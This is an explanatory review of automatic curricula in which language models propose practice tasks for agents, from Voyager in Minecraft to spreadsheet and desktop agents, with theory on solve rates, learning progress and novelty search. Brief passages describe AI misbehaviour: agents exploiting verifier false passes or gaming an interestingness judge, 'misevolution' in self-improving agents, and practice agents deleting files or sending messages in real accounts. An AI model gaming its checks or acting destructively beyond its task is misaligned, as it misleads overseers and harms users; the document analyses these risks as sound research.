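# Automatic curricula from game agents as a model for agents that set their own practice tasks in real software

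## How an agent sets its own practice tasks, and what there is to test

An automatic curriculum is a sequence of practice tasks that a program produces during learning and adjusts to what the learner can do. It is a form of curriculum learning, in which training usually starts easy and gets harder. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an introductory text, gives the example of a legged robot that learns to walk over increasingly rough ground. The curriculum is manual if a person decides when to make the ground rougher. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020), a survey from before the spread of large language models, reserves the word "automatic" for mechanisms that choose learning situations to suit the learner's capabilities.

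Many of the earlier mechanisms could only choose tasks or adjust settings that people had prepared. A language model can write a task in plain words for a situation that nobody prepared. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies this ability to an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. OpenAI's model GPT-4 invented each new task for the agent. The paper also reports an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to measure its contribution. The agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item when a random curriculum replaced GPT-4's.

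Researchers have since applied similar methods to websites, desktop programs, code repositories and business tools, where human-written training tasks are expensive and the software keeps changing. Whether the Minecraft result is a good guide to those settings depends on how the method works and which part of it produced that result.

### One cycle in Minecraft

The practice loop needs a task proposer, a model or a role played by a model, to invent the next practice task, and an agent to attempt it. It also needs a verifier to decide whether the attempt succeeded, which can be a program, a test suite or a second model acting as judge. Finally, it needs a way to store what the agent learned. Voyager uses a skill library, a collection of programs or written procedures that worked, from which the agent retrieves what it needs for later tasks.

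At the start of a game, the agent's inventory is empty. Voyager sends GPT-4 a prompt listing the inventory, nearby blocks, the agent's position, and the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 returns a line or two of reasoning and a single task. In the designers' example, the task is "Obtain a wood log." A separate call to GPT-4 writes a short program for the task, and running it in the game produces messages about errors or missing materials. In a further call, GPT-4 receives the task and the agent's new state, judges whether the attempt succeeded, and gives advice if it failed. The agent gets up to four rounds of writing, running and checking. If it succeeds, the program is added to the skill library and the task to the completed list. Otherwise, the task is added to the failed list, and GPT-4 can propose it again later.

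Now that the agent has wood, its inventory has changed, and so has the next prompt. A sensible next task is a crafting table, which takes four planks, and after that a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks at the table. Before GPT-4 writes the pickaxe program, Voyager finds the five most relevant stored programs and includes them in the prompt for GPT-4 to build on. With a pickaxe the agent can mine stone and go on to make better tools. GPT-4 chooses this order using its general knowledge of Minecraft and the agent's current state and record, without a list of tasks written in advance.

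Both the proposer and the verifier make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes proposed a "copper sword", which does not exist in the game, and that the verifier sometimes failed to count spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. An impossible task wastes four rounds. A wrong verdict does more lasting damage because it enters the record that the proposer uses to choose the next task.

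### The same cycle in a spreadsheet program

Within a year, *OS-Copilot* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to office software. Its agent, FRIDAY, was given a learning objective, such as mastering spreadsheet manipulation, and the model proposed tasks running from easy to hard. For Excel files it wrote ten tasks, solved them in code, and kept eight small tools, including one that counts elements and one that deletes sheets by name. A model acting as critic scored each tool from 0 to 10 for its likely future use, and only tools that scored above 8 were kept. On 20 spreadsheet tasks from an existing test, the success rate was 0% without this practice and 60% with it. That is a striking jump, but the test is very small, and because it compares practice only with no practice, it doesn't show whether ten tasks from a textbook would have worked as well.

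FRIDAY, like Voyager, does not change the underlying model. Other systems use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-reward actions more likely. No one has to show the agent the right actions, but someone or something has to supply the score.

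*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. The agent looks at screenshots and works the mouse and keyboard. It first explores the program and looks through documents that the researchers collected from the web. The proposer, GPT-5, then uses the screenshots from this step to write tasks. One task from the first round of training is to give the header cells A1 to F1 a light grey background.

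The agent attempts such a task eight times. A judge built from smaller models breaks the instruction into requirements, compares the screen before and after the attempt, and looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. An attempt fails if it shades the right cells but also makes an unrelated edit. The training algorithm then compares the eight attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, which is one reason the difficulty of practice tasks matters so much here.

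At the end of a round, the researchers measure the agent's solve rate on each task, which is the share of its attempts that succeed. They give GPT-5 these rates and tell it to write a new, harder task if the rate is above 0.7, and a different task of similar difficulty if it is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the rate is below 0.3, they tell it to isolate one skill the agent lacks and write a task for that skill alone. By the second round, the tasks include copying every row for a car with manual transmission into a new sheet. By the third, they include sorting a table by a custom order of regions while keeping each record intact.

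Minecraft provides its state as a list of items, and GPT-4 had learned a lot about the game in training, but a proposer that faces unfamiliar software has to find out what the software can do. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a slide editor. The agent completes the task "add a rectangle", and a separate model describes what changed on the screen, including a new panel with settings for colour and transparency. The proposer adds these settings to a written guidebook and sets a harder task, to draw a green rectangle with 50% transparency. Before the agent drew the first rectangle, the proposer had no evidence that the editor had a transparency setting to practise with.

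Sun and colleagues use three separate models as proposer, agent and judge. Voyager uses GPT-4 for all three roles. Self-play is training in which one model, or two copies of it, both sets the tasks and solves them.

Systems also differ in whether they save what the agent learns as separate skills or in the model's weights. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable artifact, such as a checklist, a prompt or a piece of code, that an agent loads before starting work while the model itself stays fixed. A person can read or delete a skill file, but can't read a change to the weights in the same way. Xue and colleagues found that their training substantially altered about 20% of the model's parameters, but an operator can't tell from that figure what the agent has learned. Voyager kept its model frozen and added to a skill library, so evidence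 from systems that retrain the model bears on its result only indirectly.

### Practice tasks and goals

A practice task is a short exercise that the agent does to learn. A goal is what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, and designers normally set it. In Voyager, GPT-4 chose only the steps toward the goal. The designers wrote the goal into the prompt as "discovering as many diverse things as possible" and added that the agent should become the best Minecraft player in the world.

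The prompt also restricts which tasks the agent can choose. It rules out digging a shelter at night because the designers wanted the agent to keep moving. It also rules out all placing, building, planting and trading because the verifier could not check them. The GPT-4 of the time received only text, so it could not look at the screen to confirm that four torches were in the right place. The curriculum was therefore limited to tasks the verifier could check. The same thing can happen in an office program, where a judge can check a cell's colour much more easily than whether a report is persuasive.

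The research literature often uses the word "goal" for both an agent's practice tasks and its ultimate purpose. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) describes goals as "internal representations of desired states of the environment", and calls an agent autotelic if it can generate, discover or select its own. In this sense, having a wood log is a goal, and Voyager sets its own goals. This means only that Voyager picks its own practice tasks, though a reader familiar with the debate about AI risk could easily take it to mean that the agent decides its ultimate purpose.

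Some experiments distinguish practice tasks from target tasks by design. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, with 256 tasks that the researchers wrote. In one set of runs, they choose a single target, such as placing a furnace or holding at least 64 wood, and leave the other tasks available as auxiliary training. Success on the auxiliary tasks counts only so far as it helps the agent reach the target. In another set of runs, all 256 tasks count equally, so every practice task is also a target. Most work with real software resembles the single-target runs, because the agent practises on tasks from the proposer and the researchers score it on a separate benchmark that people wrote.

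### Four questions about learning, and a fifth about risk

Voyager's random curriculum differed from GPT-4's in more than one way. It set tasks without regard to what the agent could yet do, and it had no preference for things the agent had not done before. A 93% drop therefore leaves open which difference mattered. Four questions need separate experiments:

1. Can self-proposed tasks stand in for tasks that people write?
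2. Does adapting tasks to the learner beat a fixed set?
3. Does aiming at a chosen difficulty add anything beyond checking that tasks are valid?
4. Does judging novelty or interest add anything beyond difficulty?

The cleanest way to test question 1 is to train the same agent twice, with the same verifier and budget, once on human tasks and once on a model's tasks, and then test both versions on tasks from neither set. Comparing the tasks is easier but gives weaker evidence. *AutoGym* (2026), which describes a system for generating practice environments, reports eight attempts at each generated office task and compares the spread of difficulty with that of 300 tasks from human experts. A close match would show that the two sets are about equally hard, but an agent might still learn less from the generated tasks. Even a clear yes to question 1 would not show that Voyager's method works, because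 a model could write a thousand good tasks in one batch without using any information about the learner.

Question 2 involves the learner, and it has a confound. An adaptive curriculum also supplies new tasks, which help by themselves if the agent has begun to memorise the old ones. Xue and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons. One agent trained for the same number of steps on first-round tasks only. Another received new tasks each round from a proposer that did not see the solve rates, and only the comparison with this agent isolates the effect of adaptation.

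A task is valid if the agent's environment makes it possible and the verifier can check it. The copper sword is invalid because the environment doesn't make it possible. Question 3 is hard to isolate because a validity check can unintentionally change how difficult the tasks are. *GRADUS* (2026), a study of agents that work under business rules such as an airline's refund policy, reports that existing pipelines keep only the tasks that the proposing model solves at once, which biases the training data towards easy behaviour. A fair experiment has to hold the validity check constant and vary only the difficulty.

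It is also unclear how well models can write tasks of a chosen difficulty. *AutoDataBench* (2026) reports a test in which five frontier agents wrote training tasks for another model. None scored above 0.20 out of 1, and between 75% and 85% of their tasks failed the difficulty requirement, which was checked before quality. The agents could identify a weakness in the other model's record, but they could not write a task that it would solve some of the time. A loop can work around this by measuring solve rates after tasks have been attempted. It can also track learning progress, which is the recent change in an agent's solve rate on a task, and favour tasks on which the agent is improving. Both methods need a reliable measure of success. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without one, proposed tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

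That paper also gives a reason to ask question 4, which is that a proposer left to itself tends to drift towards clean, familiar tasks like those in its training data. One remedy is a novelty criterion, a rule that prefers tasks or outcomes unlike those already seen. The other is an interestingness judgement, in which a language model judges whether people would find a task new and worthwhile, given the tasks already done. Prompts tend to combine these remedies with instructions about difficulty, which makes their effects hard to separate. Voyager's prompt specifies tasks that are "not too hard" and also "novel and interesting". *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for team combat games that requires an "interesting" next task, forbids repeats, and calls for a harder task or another map above a 70% win rate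 and an easier task or another map below 30%. If an agent does well under such a prompt, the win-rate rule alone could be responsible. Testing this requires a run that keeps the rule but removes any mention of interest.

Risk is a fifth and separate matter, because an agent could learn quickly from tasks it chose and become less safe as it does so. Shao and colleagues (2025) called this kind of harmful, unintended change in a self-improving agent "misevolution". An agent could also do damage while learning nothing. Wang and colleagues called Minecraft "safe and harmless", and a failed experiment there uses up some virtual wood, but an agent practising in someone's real mailbox or accounts can delete files or send messages. Xue and colleagues kept their agent's practice inside controlled virtual machines and instructed it not to modify, delete or send anything while it looked through sample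 documents. These hazards come with tool access, whoever picks the tasks. To find out what self-chosen practice adds to them, a researcher needs to compare the agent with a second one that has the same tools and training but gets its tasks from people.

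## What theory says makes a good practice task

A task proposer can write far more practice tasks than an agent has time to attempt, so a practice loop needs a rule for choosing among them. Voyager's prompt combined difficulty with novelty and interest. Researchers had studied difficulty and novelty separately for years before language models could write tasks, and their mathematical work shows how choosing tasks by each criterion helps a learner and where it falls short.

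### Difficulty when the reward is pass or fail

Many systems train agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt at a task with the average of its group. For example, suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, and a verifier gives each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each fail scores −0.25. GRPO then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

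How often this happens depends on the solve rate, s. If the attempts are independent, all eight pass with probability s⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1−s)⁸. The variance of the outcome, s(1−s), measures how much results differ from one attempt to the next. The last column below shows the average number of attempts needed to get at least one pass and one fail, using the formula 1/(s(1−s)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

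| Solve rate s | Variance s(1−s) | Chance that all 8 attempts agree | Average attempts until both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 6% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 3 |

The numbers are symmetrical, so a task with a success rate of 0.9 has the same values as one at 0.1. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets s in the variance as a measure of how many successes the agent has to learn from, and 1−s as a measure of how much room it has to improve. The table also supports the band of 0.3 to 0.7 that Xue and colleagues used for their spreadsheet agent, since no more than about 6% of groups in that range give no signal.

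A single pass among eight attempts gives a noisy signal. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains, the algorithm has to estimate what success looks like from one example. If the agent clicked an irrelevant menu during its only successful attempt, training reinforces that click along with the useful ones.

Experiments support the zero-signal prediction. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 maths problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The learning signal vanished, and the main remaining influence was a term that holds the model close to its starting point. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that call software tools. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports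 a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's performance. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause.

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on how much one training step can improve a model. A training step moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. For a small step, the improvement is roughly proportional to the square of the gradient's length. Under certain assumptions, that square is at most s(1−s) times a factor that depends on the model, where s is the model's success rate on the task. If two tasks share the same factor, the limit at s = 0.1 is 36% of the limit at s = 0.5.

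The bound is only an upper limit, so a task with a success rate of 0.5 may still teach the model very little. GRPO in its usual form also isn't subject to the bound, because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the dependence on s(1−s). A group still contributes nothing when all its attempts get the same score.

In practice the gains were modest. Foster and colleagues trained small models on the maths questions with the highest variance. With one algorithm, test accuracy on competition problems rose from 19.1% to 21.8%, and training matched the previous best score in 2.5 times fewer steps. With GRPO and a larger set of questions, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 37.1%. A model that had already been heavily trained barely improved, even though many questions with middling solve rates remained. The questions came from existing datasets, so the experiments did not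 test whether a model can invent useful tasks.

A proposer also has to meet the rule on each task, not just on average across a batch. If an agent always solves five tasks and always fails another five, the average solve rate is 0.5, but none of the ten gives a signal. Similarly, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that a predicted solve rate of 0.5 may mean only that the predictor can't separate very easy questions from very hard ones.

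A task that the agent always fails can still be useful. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that many such problems become learnable if the model receives the start of a worked solution. The single-skill tasks that Xue and colleagues requested at low solve rates serve a similar purpose.

### Learning progress

A middling solve rate is a poor guide to how useful a task is for practice when chance limits success. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, give an example from Minecraft. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20% of games start there, its solve rate can't rise above 20%, however well it has learned the task. Foster and colleagues mention a purer case, in which a model guesses the result of a coin flip. The solve rate is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum,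 but the model has nothing to learn. A curriculum based on solve rate would have much the same problem with a web form that times out half the time.

Learning progress measures the change in the solve rate instead of its level:

LP = |s(now) − s(earlier)|

Learning progress here is the change in solve rate from the start to the end of a fixed window of training. Suppose that over one window task A rises from 20% to 40%, while task B stays at 50%. The current variance is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so a rule based on variance ranks B slightly higher. Learning progress is 0.20 for A and 0 for B, so a curriculum that allocates practice in proportion to learning progress would give all of it to A. Once A levels off, its learning progress also falls to zero, and the curriculum shifts practice to any tasks that are still improving.

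The vertical bars in the formula mean that a fall in performance counts as much as a rise. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) used this absolute version in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* so that the curriculum would return to skills the agent was losing. Kanitscheider and colleagues compared it with a version that counted only improvement. With that version, an agent that got better at collecting saplings received more sapling tasks, spent more time on the surface, and forgot how to mine. The number of items it could obtain collapsed and recovered repeatedly.

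The two solve rates are hard to measure. If an agent makes eight attempts at the start of the window and eight at the end, a task whose true solve rate stays at 0.50 will appear to change by about 0.20 on average, up or down, purely by chance. That is as large as task A's real progress. More attempts reduce the noise, and a longer window makes real change easier to see, but a very long window hides recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues dealt with this by keeping two running averages of each task's solve rate, one fast and one slow, and using the difference between them.

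The researchers tested the method on 107 Minecraft items that the agent had to obtain on command. An item counted as learned once the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. With tasks drawn at random, the agent learned 17 items. A bonus for collecting any listed item raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items the agent could not yet reliably obtain raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum brought the total to 82, so most of the gain came from the bonus. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but the researchers report little variation between runs.

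The task list in that experiment also contained six items that the researchers later realised were impossible to obtain. Choosing tasks by learning progress works well despite this mistake, because performance on an impossible task doesn't change and the task soon drops out of the practice schedule. But performance doesn't change on a task the agent simply hasn't solved yet, either. Portelas and colleagues chose 20% of tasks at random to detect when such a task became learnable.

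Choosing practice tasks by learning progress requires no advance knowledge of the tasks, but a curriculum built with that knowledge can do better. In simulated obstacle courses, a short-legged walker trained on tracks chosen by learning progress mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, well ahead of random practice. With a hand-designed curriculum based on expert knowledge of which tracks were easy, it mastered more than 20%.

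Choosing tasks by learning progress helps an agent avoid impossible and random tasks, but not pointless ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. If each arrangement takes a little practice, the agent makes real learning progress every time. An agent in a spreadsheet program could likewise spend months learning to reproduce one colour scheme after another.

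### Novelty search and the noisy TV

One way to avoid repetition is to reward difference directly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this with simulated robots in mazes. The program evolved the robots' neural networks by repeatedly keeping and varying the highest scorers. In the ordinary version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, so robots that entered them scored well and their descendants stayed there.

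In novelty search, the score ignores the exit. It is the average distance between a robot's behaviour, x, and the k most similar behaviours among its current rivals and an archive of earlier discoveries:

novelty(x) = [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ)] / k

Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by where it stopped. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the nearest stopping points on record, so if the three nearest are 2, 3 and 4 units away, its novelty is 3. Once robots have filled the dead ends, a robot can score well only by stopping somewhere new, and eventually one reaches the exit. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while search using the ordinary score solved it in 3.

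Then they removed two of the outer walls. A robot could now wander into the empty space outside and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score succeeded in 2.

This result is relevant to Voyager, whose main measure of success was the number of distinct items discovered. Minecraft resembles the maze with its walls intact. The list of items is finite, and many new items require tools or materials that the agent has to obtain first, so finding something new usually means becoming more capable. An office program has far fewer such constraints. An agent can produce an unlimited number of different spreadsheets by typing different numbers into them. In theory, then, a novelty criterion should work less well outside the game, unless novelty is defined to exclude trivial differences.

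How well novelty search works depends heavily on that definition. Lehman and Stanley found that it still worked when they divided the maze into a fairly coarse grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical. But when they described each robot only by how close it came to the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because this measure lumped together robots in different places.

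Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning have a related problem. They reward an agent for reaching situations that its predictive model did not predict. Random static on a television is impossible to predict, so an agent in front of it keeps collecting reward without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it in a virtual maze, where adding such a television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

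The harm from this kind of distraction varies with the setting. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that a novelty-driven agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as a comparison agent, yet its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other. Real software has many possible equivalents of the noisy television, including live share prices, news feeds and rotating advertisements, so an agent rewarded for unfamiliar screens could score well by refreshing a page.

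*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how ignoring everything the agent can't influence failed as a fix once researchers gave the agent a remote control. The paper traces an older remedy, rewarding the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. This is learning progress again, applied to predictions. Static never becomes more predictable, so watching it stops earning reward.

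*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) builds both requirements into a definition. A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things the observer can't yet predict, and if seeing more of its history makes its output easier to predict. Sigaud and colleagues had required only that an observer keep finding something new. Under the stricter definition, television static fails because the observer soon learns its overall distribution, and then nothing about it is new. A television that switches to an unrelated channel at intervals stays new, but it fails because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

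The silverware problem is harder to rule out because Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which observer to use, and what counts as interesting depends on which features the observer chooses to predict. An observer who tracks the position of every fork will keep finding novelty in the drawer, but one who tracks only whether the table is ready for dinner won't.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

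Zhang and colleagues propose using a language model to choose practice tasks. They observe that people can often tell whether a task is worth trying but struggle to write down a rule for it. However, people write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, and language models learn from that writing. A program can therefore give a model a description of what the agent already does well and have it pick which of the available tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the agent can already sort a table by one column, the model could reject sorting by another column and suggest combining two tables.

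A task that the model rates as interesting may be far beyond the agent's ability, so a measure of difficulty is still needed. OMNI, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on such ratings, therefore uses learning progress as well.

Their case against formulas rests partly on Goodhart's law, which they quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They apply it to hand-made measures of novelty, but a language model's verdict is also a measure. How much that matters depends on how strongly a system is optimized to score well on it. In Voyager this optimization was weak, because GPT-4 proposed one task at a time and no training rewarded it for impressing a judge. If training rewarded a proposer for high interestingness scores, the proposer could learn which descriptions score well, and a dull exercise described imaginatively might score higher than a useful one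 described plainly.

A second objection is that the model may rate tasks as interesting merely because they are familiar. Players have written a great deal about Minecraft, including the order in which to make tools, so a model can probably suggest a worthwhile next step there. Few people have written publicly about one company's invoicing system, so a model may suggest exercises common to all office software instead. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* describes a similar drift towards clean, familiar tasks. A fair test of this prediction would need software that is rarely described in the model's training data.

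The tasks people find interesting can also differ from the ones they want an agent to do, since people often hand work to an agent because they find it tedious. Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to include "worthwhile", which allows for dull but valuable tasks, but the model then needs information about what is valuable to a particular user.

### What these rules assume about the software

Solve rates and learning progress both depend on a reliable verifier. If a task is impossible but the verifier wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts, the measured solve rate is 0.1, and 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain both a pass and a fail. Training will then reinforce whatever behaviour produced the false passes. Learning progress gives little protection, because the measured solve rate will rise as the agent gets better at producing them. Novelty search doesn't use a pass or fail result,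 but it needs a sensible way to compare outcomes. An interestingness judgement relies on a record of what the agent can already do, and in a system like Voyager the verifier supplies that record.

Attempts also have to be quick. Foster and colleagues sampled about four times as many answers as usual in their smaller experiments. For one algorithm, this raised the sampling time per training step from 20 to 80 seconds, but the rest of the step took 200 seconds, so the total grew by only about a quarter. The increase may be larger for a desktop agent that has to wait for windows to open and pages to load. A common approach, which *DAPO* (2025) describes, discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the discarded attempts have already used compute by then, and instead estimates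 difficulty beforehand. Measuring learning progress also requires returning to the same task later. Judging interestingness takes only a call to a model before the agent starts, which makes it attractive where attempts are slow.

Comparing attempts fairly also requires a way to reset the software. If the first attempt deletes a sheet or sends an invoice, the second starts from a different state, and a difference in outcome may have nothing to do with the agent's choices. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't reset their Minecraft world after every task, but they could average over a huge number of attempts, and mistakes harmed nobody. An operator can't run that many attempts on a live customer account, where mistakes could do harm, so the practice has to take place in a copy.

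Even when all these conditions hold, the mathematics predicts only which tasks an agent can learn from, not which skills its users need. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that variance does not measure whether a question is "worth learning". They also found that success on practice questions transferred only partly. On one set of school maths problems, accuracy approached 95% in training but stayed below 60% on the test. Portelas and colleagues aim to maximise average competence across all tasks, weighted by importance, but they set every weight to 1 in their experiments. For an agent in an accounts department, someone would have to decide that reconciling invoices deserves more weight than drawing charts, because solve rates and novelty scores don't measure how important a task is.

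## Ablations in Minecraft: what happened when Voyager's curriculum was replaced

In Voyager, GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's situation and estimates what the agent could manage next, without calculating a solve rate or learning progress. To find out how much this contributes, Wang and colleagues gave one version of the agent random tasks and another a hand-written list. Both versions discovered fewer items than the original. But the random curriculum did so badly that almost any sensible order of tasks might have beaten it, and the researchers had designed their list for a different goal from the one they measured.

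### What GPT-4 had to go on

The curriculum prompt opens with instructions for GPT-4 to act as a mentor and name one task in a short form such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". It should repeat a task only if the agent needs more materials for a harder one. The designers also told it to look for rare resources and upgrade tools with better materials. That is a strong hint about how to progress in Minecraft, where players move from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones.

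The prompt then describes the agent's current state to GPT-4, adding more information as the agent completes tasks. At first it lists the agent's equipment, position and nearby blocks, but only ten basic kinds of item from its inventory. It adds nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, the type of terrain after ten, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to begin with basic skills, so this schedule is a small hand-made curriculum inside the automatic one.

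After fifteen tasks, the prompt also includes background knowledge. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes five to ten questions, such as which ores occur in a sparse jungle, and then answers them. It can consult a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues considered this optional because GPT-3.5 had already learned about the game in training. They expected such a source to help more in fields its training had not covered.

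Finally, the prompt includes the record of completed and failed tasks. The agent gets up to four rounds per task, and each round counts as one prompting iteration, so a run of 160 iterations can include at most 40 failed tasks.

### The published results

In three runs of 160 iterations, Voyager discovered 63, 58 and 67 different items. AutoGPT, a program that uses GPT-4 to break a broad goal into subgoals, found 11, 22 and 25. Agents using ReAct and Reflexion, two simpler ways of prompting GPT-4, never found more than five. These counts treat oak, birch and spruce planks as separate discoveries, so an agent can raise its score by travelling. Voyager crossed twelve kinds of terrain in the run with 67 items and five in the run with 58.

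The table shows the effect of changing one component at a time. The last column applies each reported effect to the average of 63.

| Change to Voyager | Reported effect on items discovered | Approximate number left |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of GPT-4's | 93% fewer | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code in place of GPT-4 | 5.7 times fewer | 11 |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer | 17 |
| No skill library | Progress levels off late in the run | No figure given |
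| Ten-step list written by the researchers | Fewer | No figure given |

The losses add up to far more than 100% because the components depend on each other. A good sequence of tasks, for example, helps little if the agent can't carry them out. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code, the agent found only about 11 items, even though GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results.

Removing self-verification affected the record from which GPT-4 chooses tasks, and it also reduced the number of tasks the agent could attempt. The agent could no longer check whether it had succeeded, so it spent four rounds on every task, even if it had completed the task in the first. This limited it to 40 tasks in the whole run, so some of the 73% loss may be due to wasted time.

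Wang and colleagues also counted the iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material. The fractions show how many out of three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | 0/3 |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | 0/3 |
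| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

Voyager was the only agent to make a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so it can't show that the skill library made the difference. The paper's claim that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 by Voyager's 6. The exact ratios deserve little weight because AutoGPT's results varied so widely. Its iron-tool figure has an average of 135 and a standard deviation of 103, which would be impossible if all three runs had finished within the stated limit of 160.

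In a further test, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not practised, with a limit of 50 iterations.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT | 0/3 each | 0/3 each | 0/3 each | 0/3 each |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | 0/3 | 30 (2/3) |
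| Voyager without skill library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

The skill library saved Voyager time. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but usually needed more iterations. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when it received the library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, takes this as early evidence that a library can remain useful without the agent that built it.

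This test did not use the automatic curriculum, because GPT-4 broke each assigned task into subgoals instead. The curriculum had only supplied the earlier practice that built the library. To measure the value of that practice, the researchers would have needed to build three libraries, one from random tasks, one from their own list and one from GPT-4's tasks, and then give each library to the same agent in a new world. They did not run this comparison, which is the most important one for anyone who wants practice to improve later work.

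### Why random tasks failed

To make the random curriculum, Wang and colleagues collected 101 items that Voyager had obtained and picked one at random as each next task. Every item on the list existed in the game, which was an advantage over GPT-4's curriculum, but the list was otherwise very hard. An agent with an empty inventory might have to make a diamond sword, which requires an iron pickaxe to mine the diamonds. An agent in the snow might have to find a cactus, which Voyager had collected in a desert. Even the full Voyager never found more than 67 items in one published run, so no published run covered more than two-thirds of the list.

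The agent had up to four iterations for each of these tasks and ended with about four items. AutoGPT averaged 19 without a skill library or a verifier. The random version had both, and GPT-4 wrote its code, so following a random curriculum seems to have been worse than using a much simpler agent. The comparison shows that the 93% figure measures GPT-4's curriculum against an unusually poor alternative. It doesn't show that a language model is unnecessary, because AutoGPT also relied on GPT-4 to choose its subgoals.

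A more informative test would use a program, with no language model, to choose at random among Minecraft items whose ingredients the agent already holds. If the agent then found 50 items, most of the curriculum's benefit would come from following the order of the recipes. If it found ten, GPT-4 would be contributing something more, perhaps by considering the terrain or by preferring things the agent had not tried.

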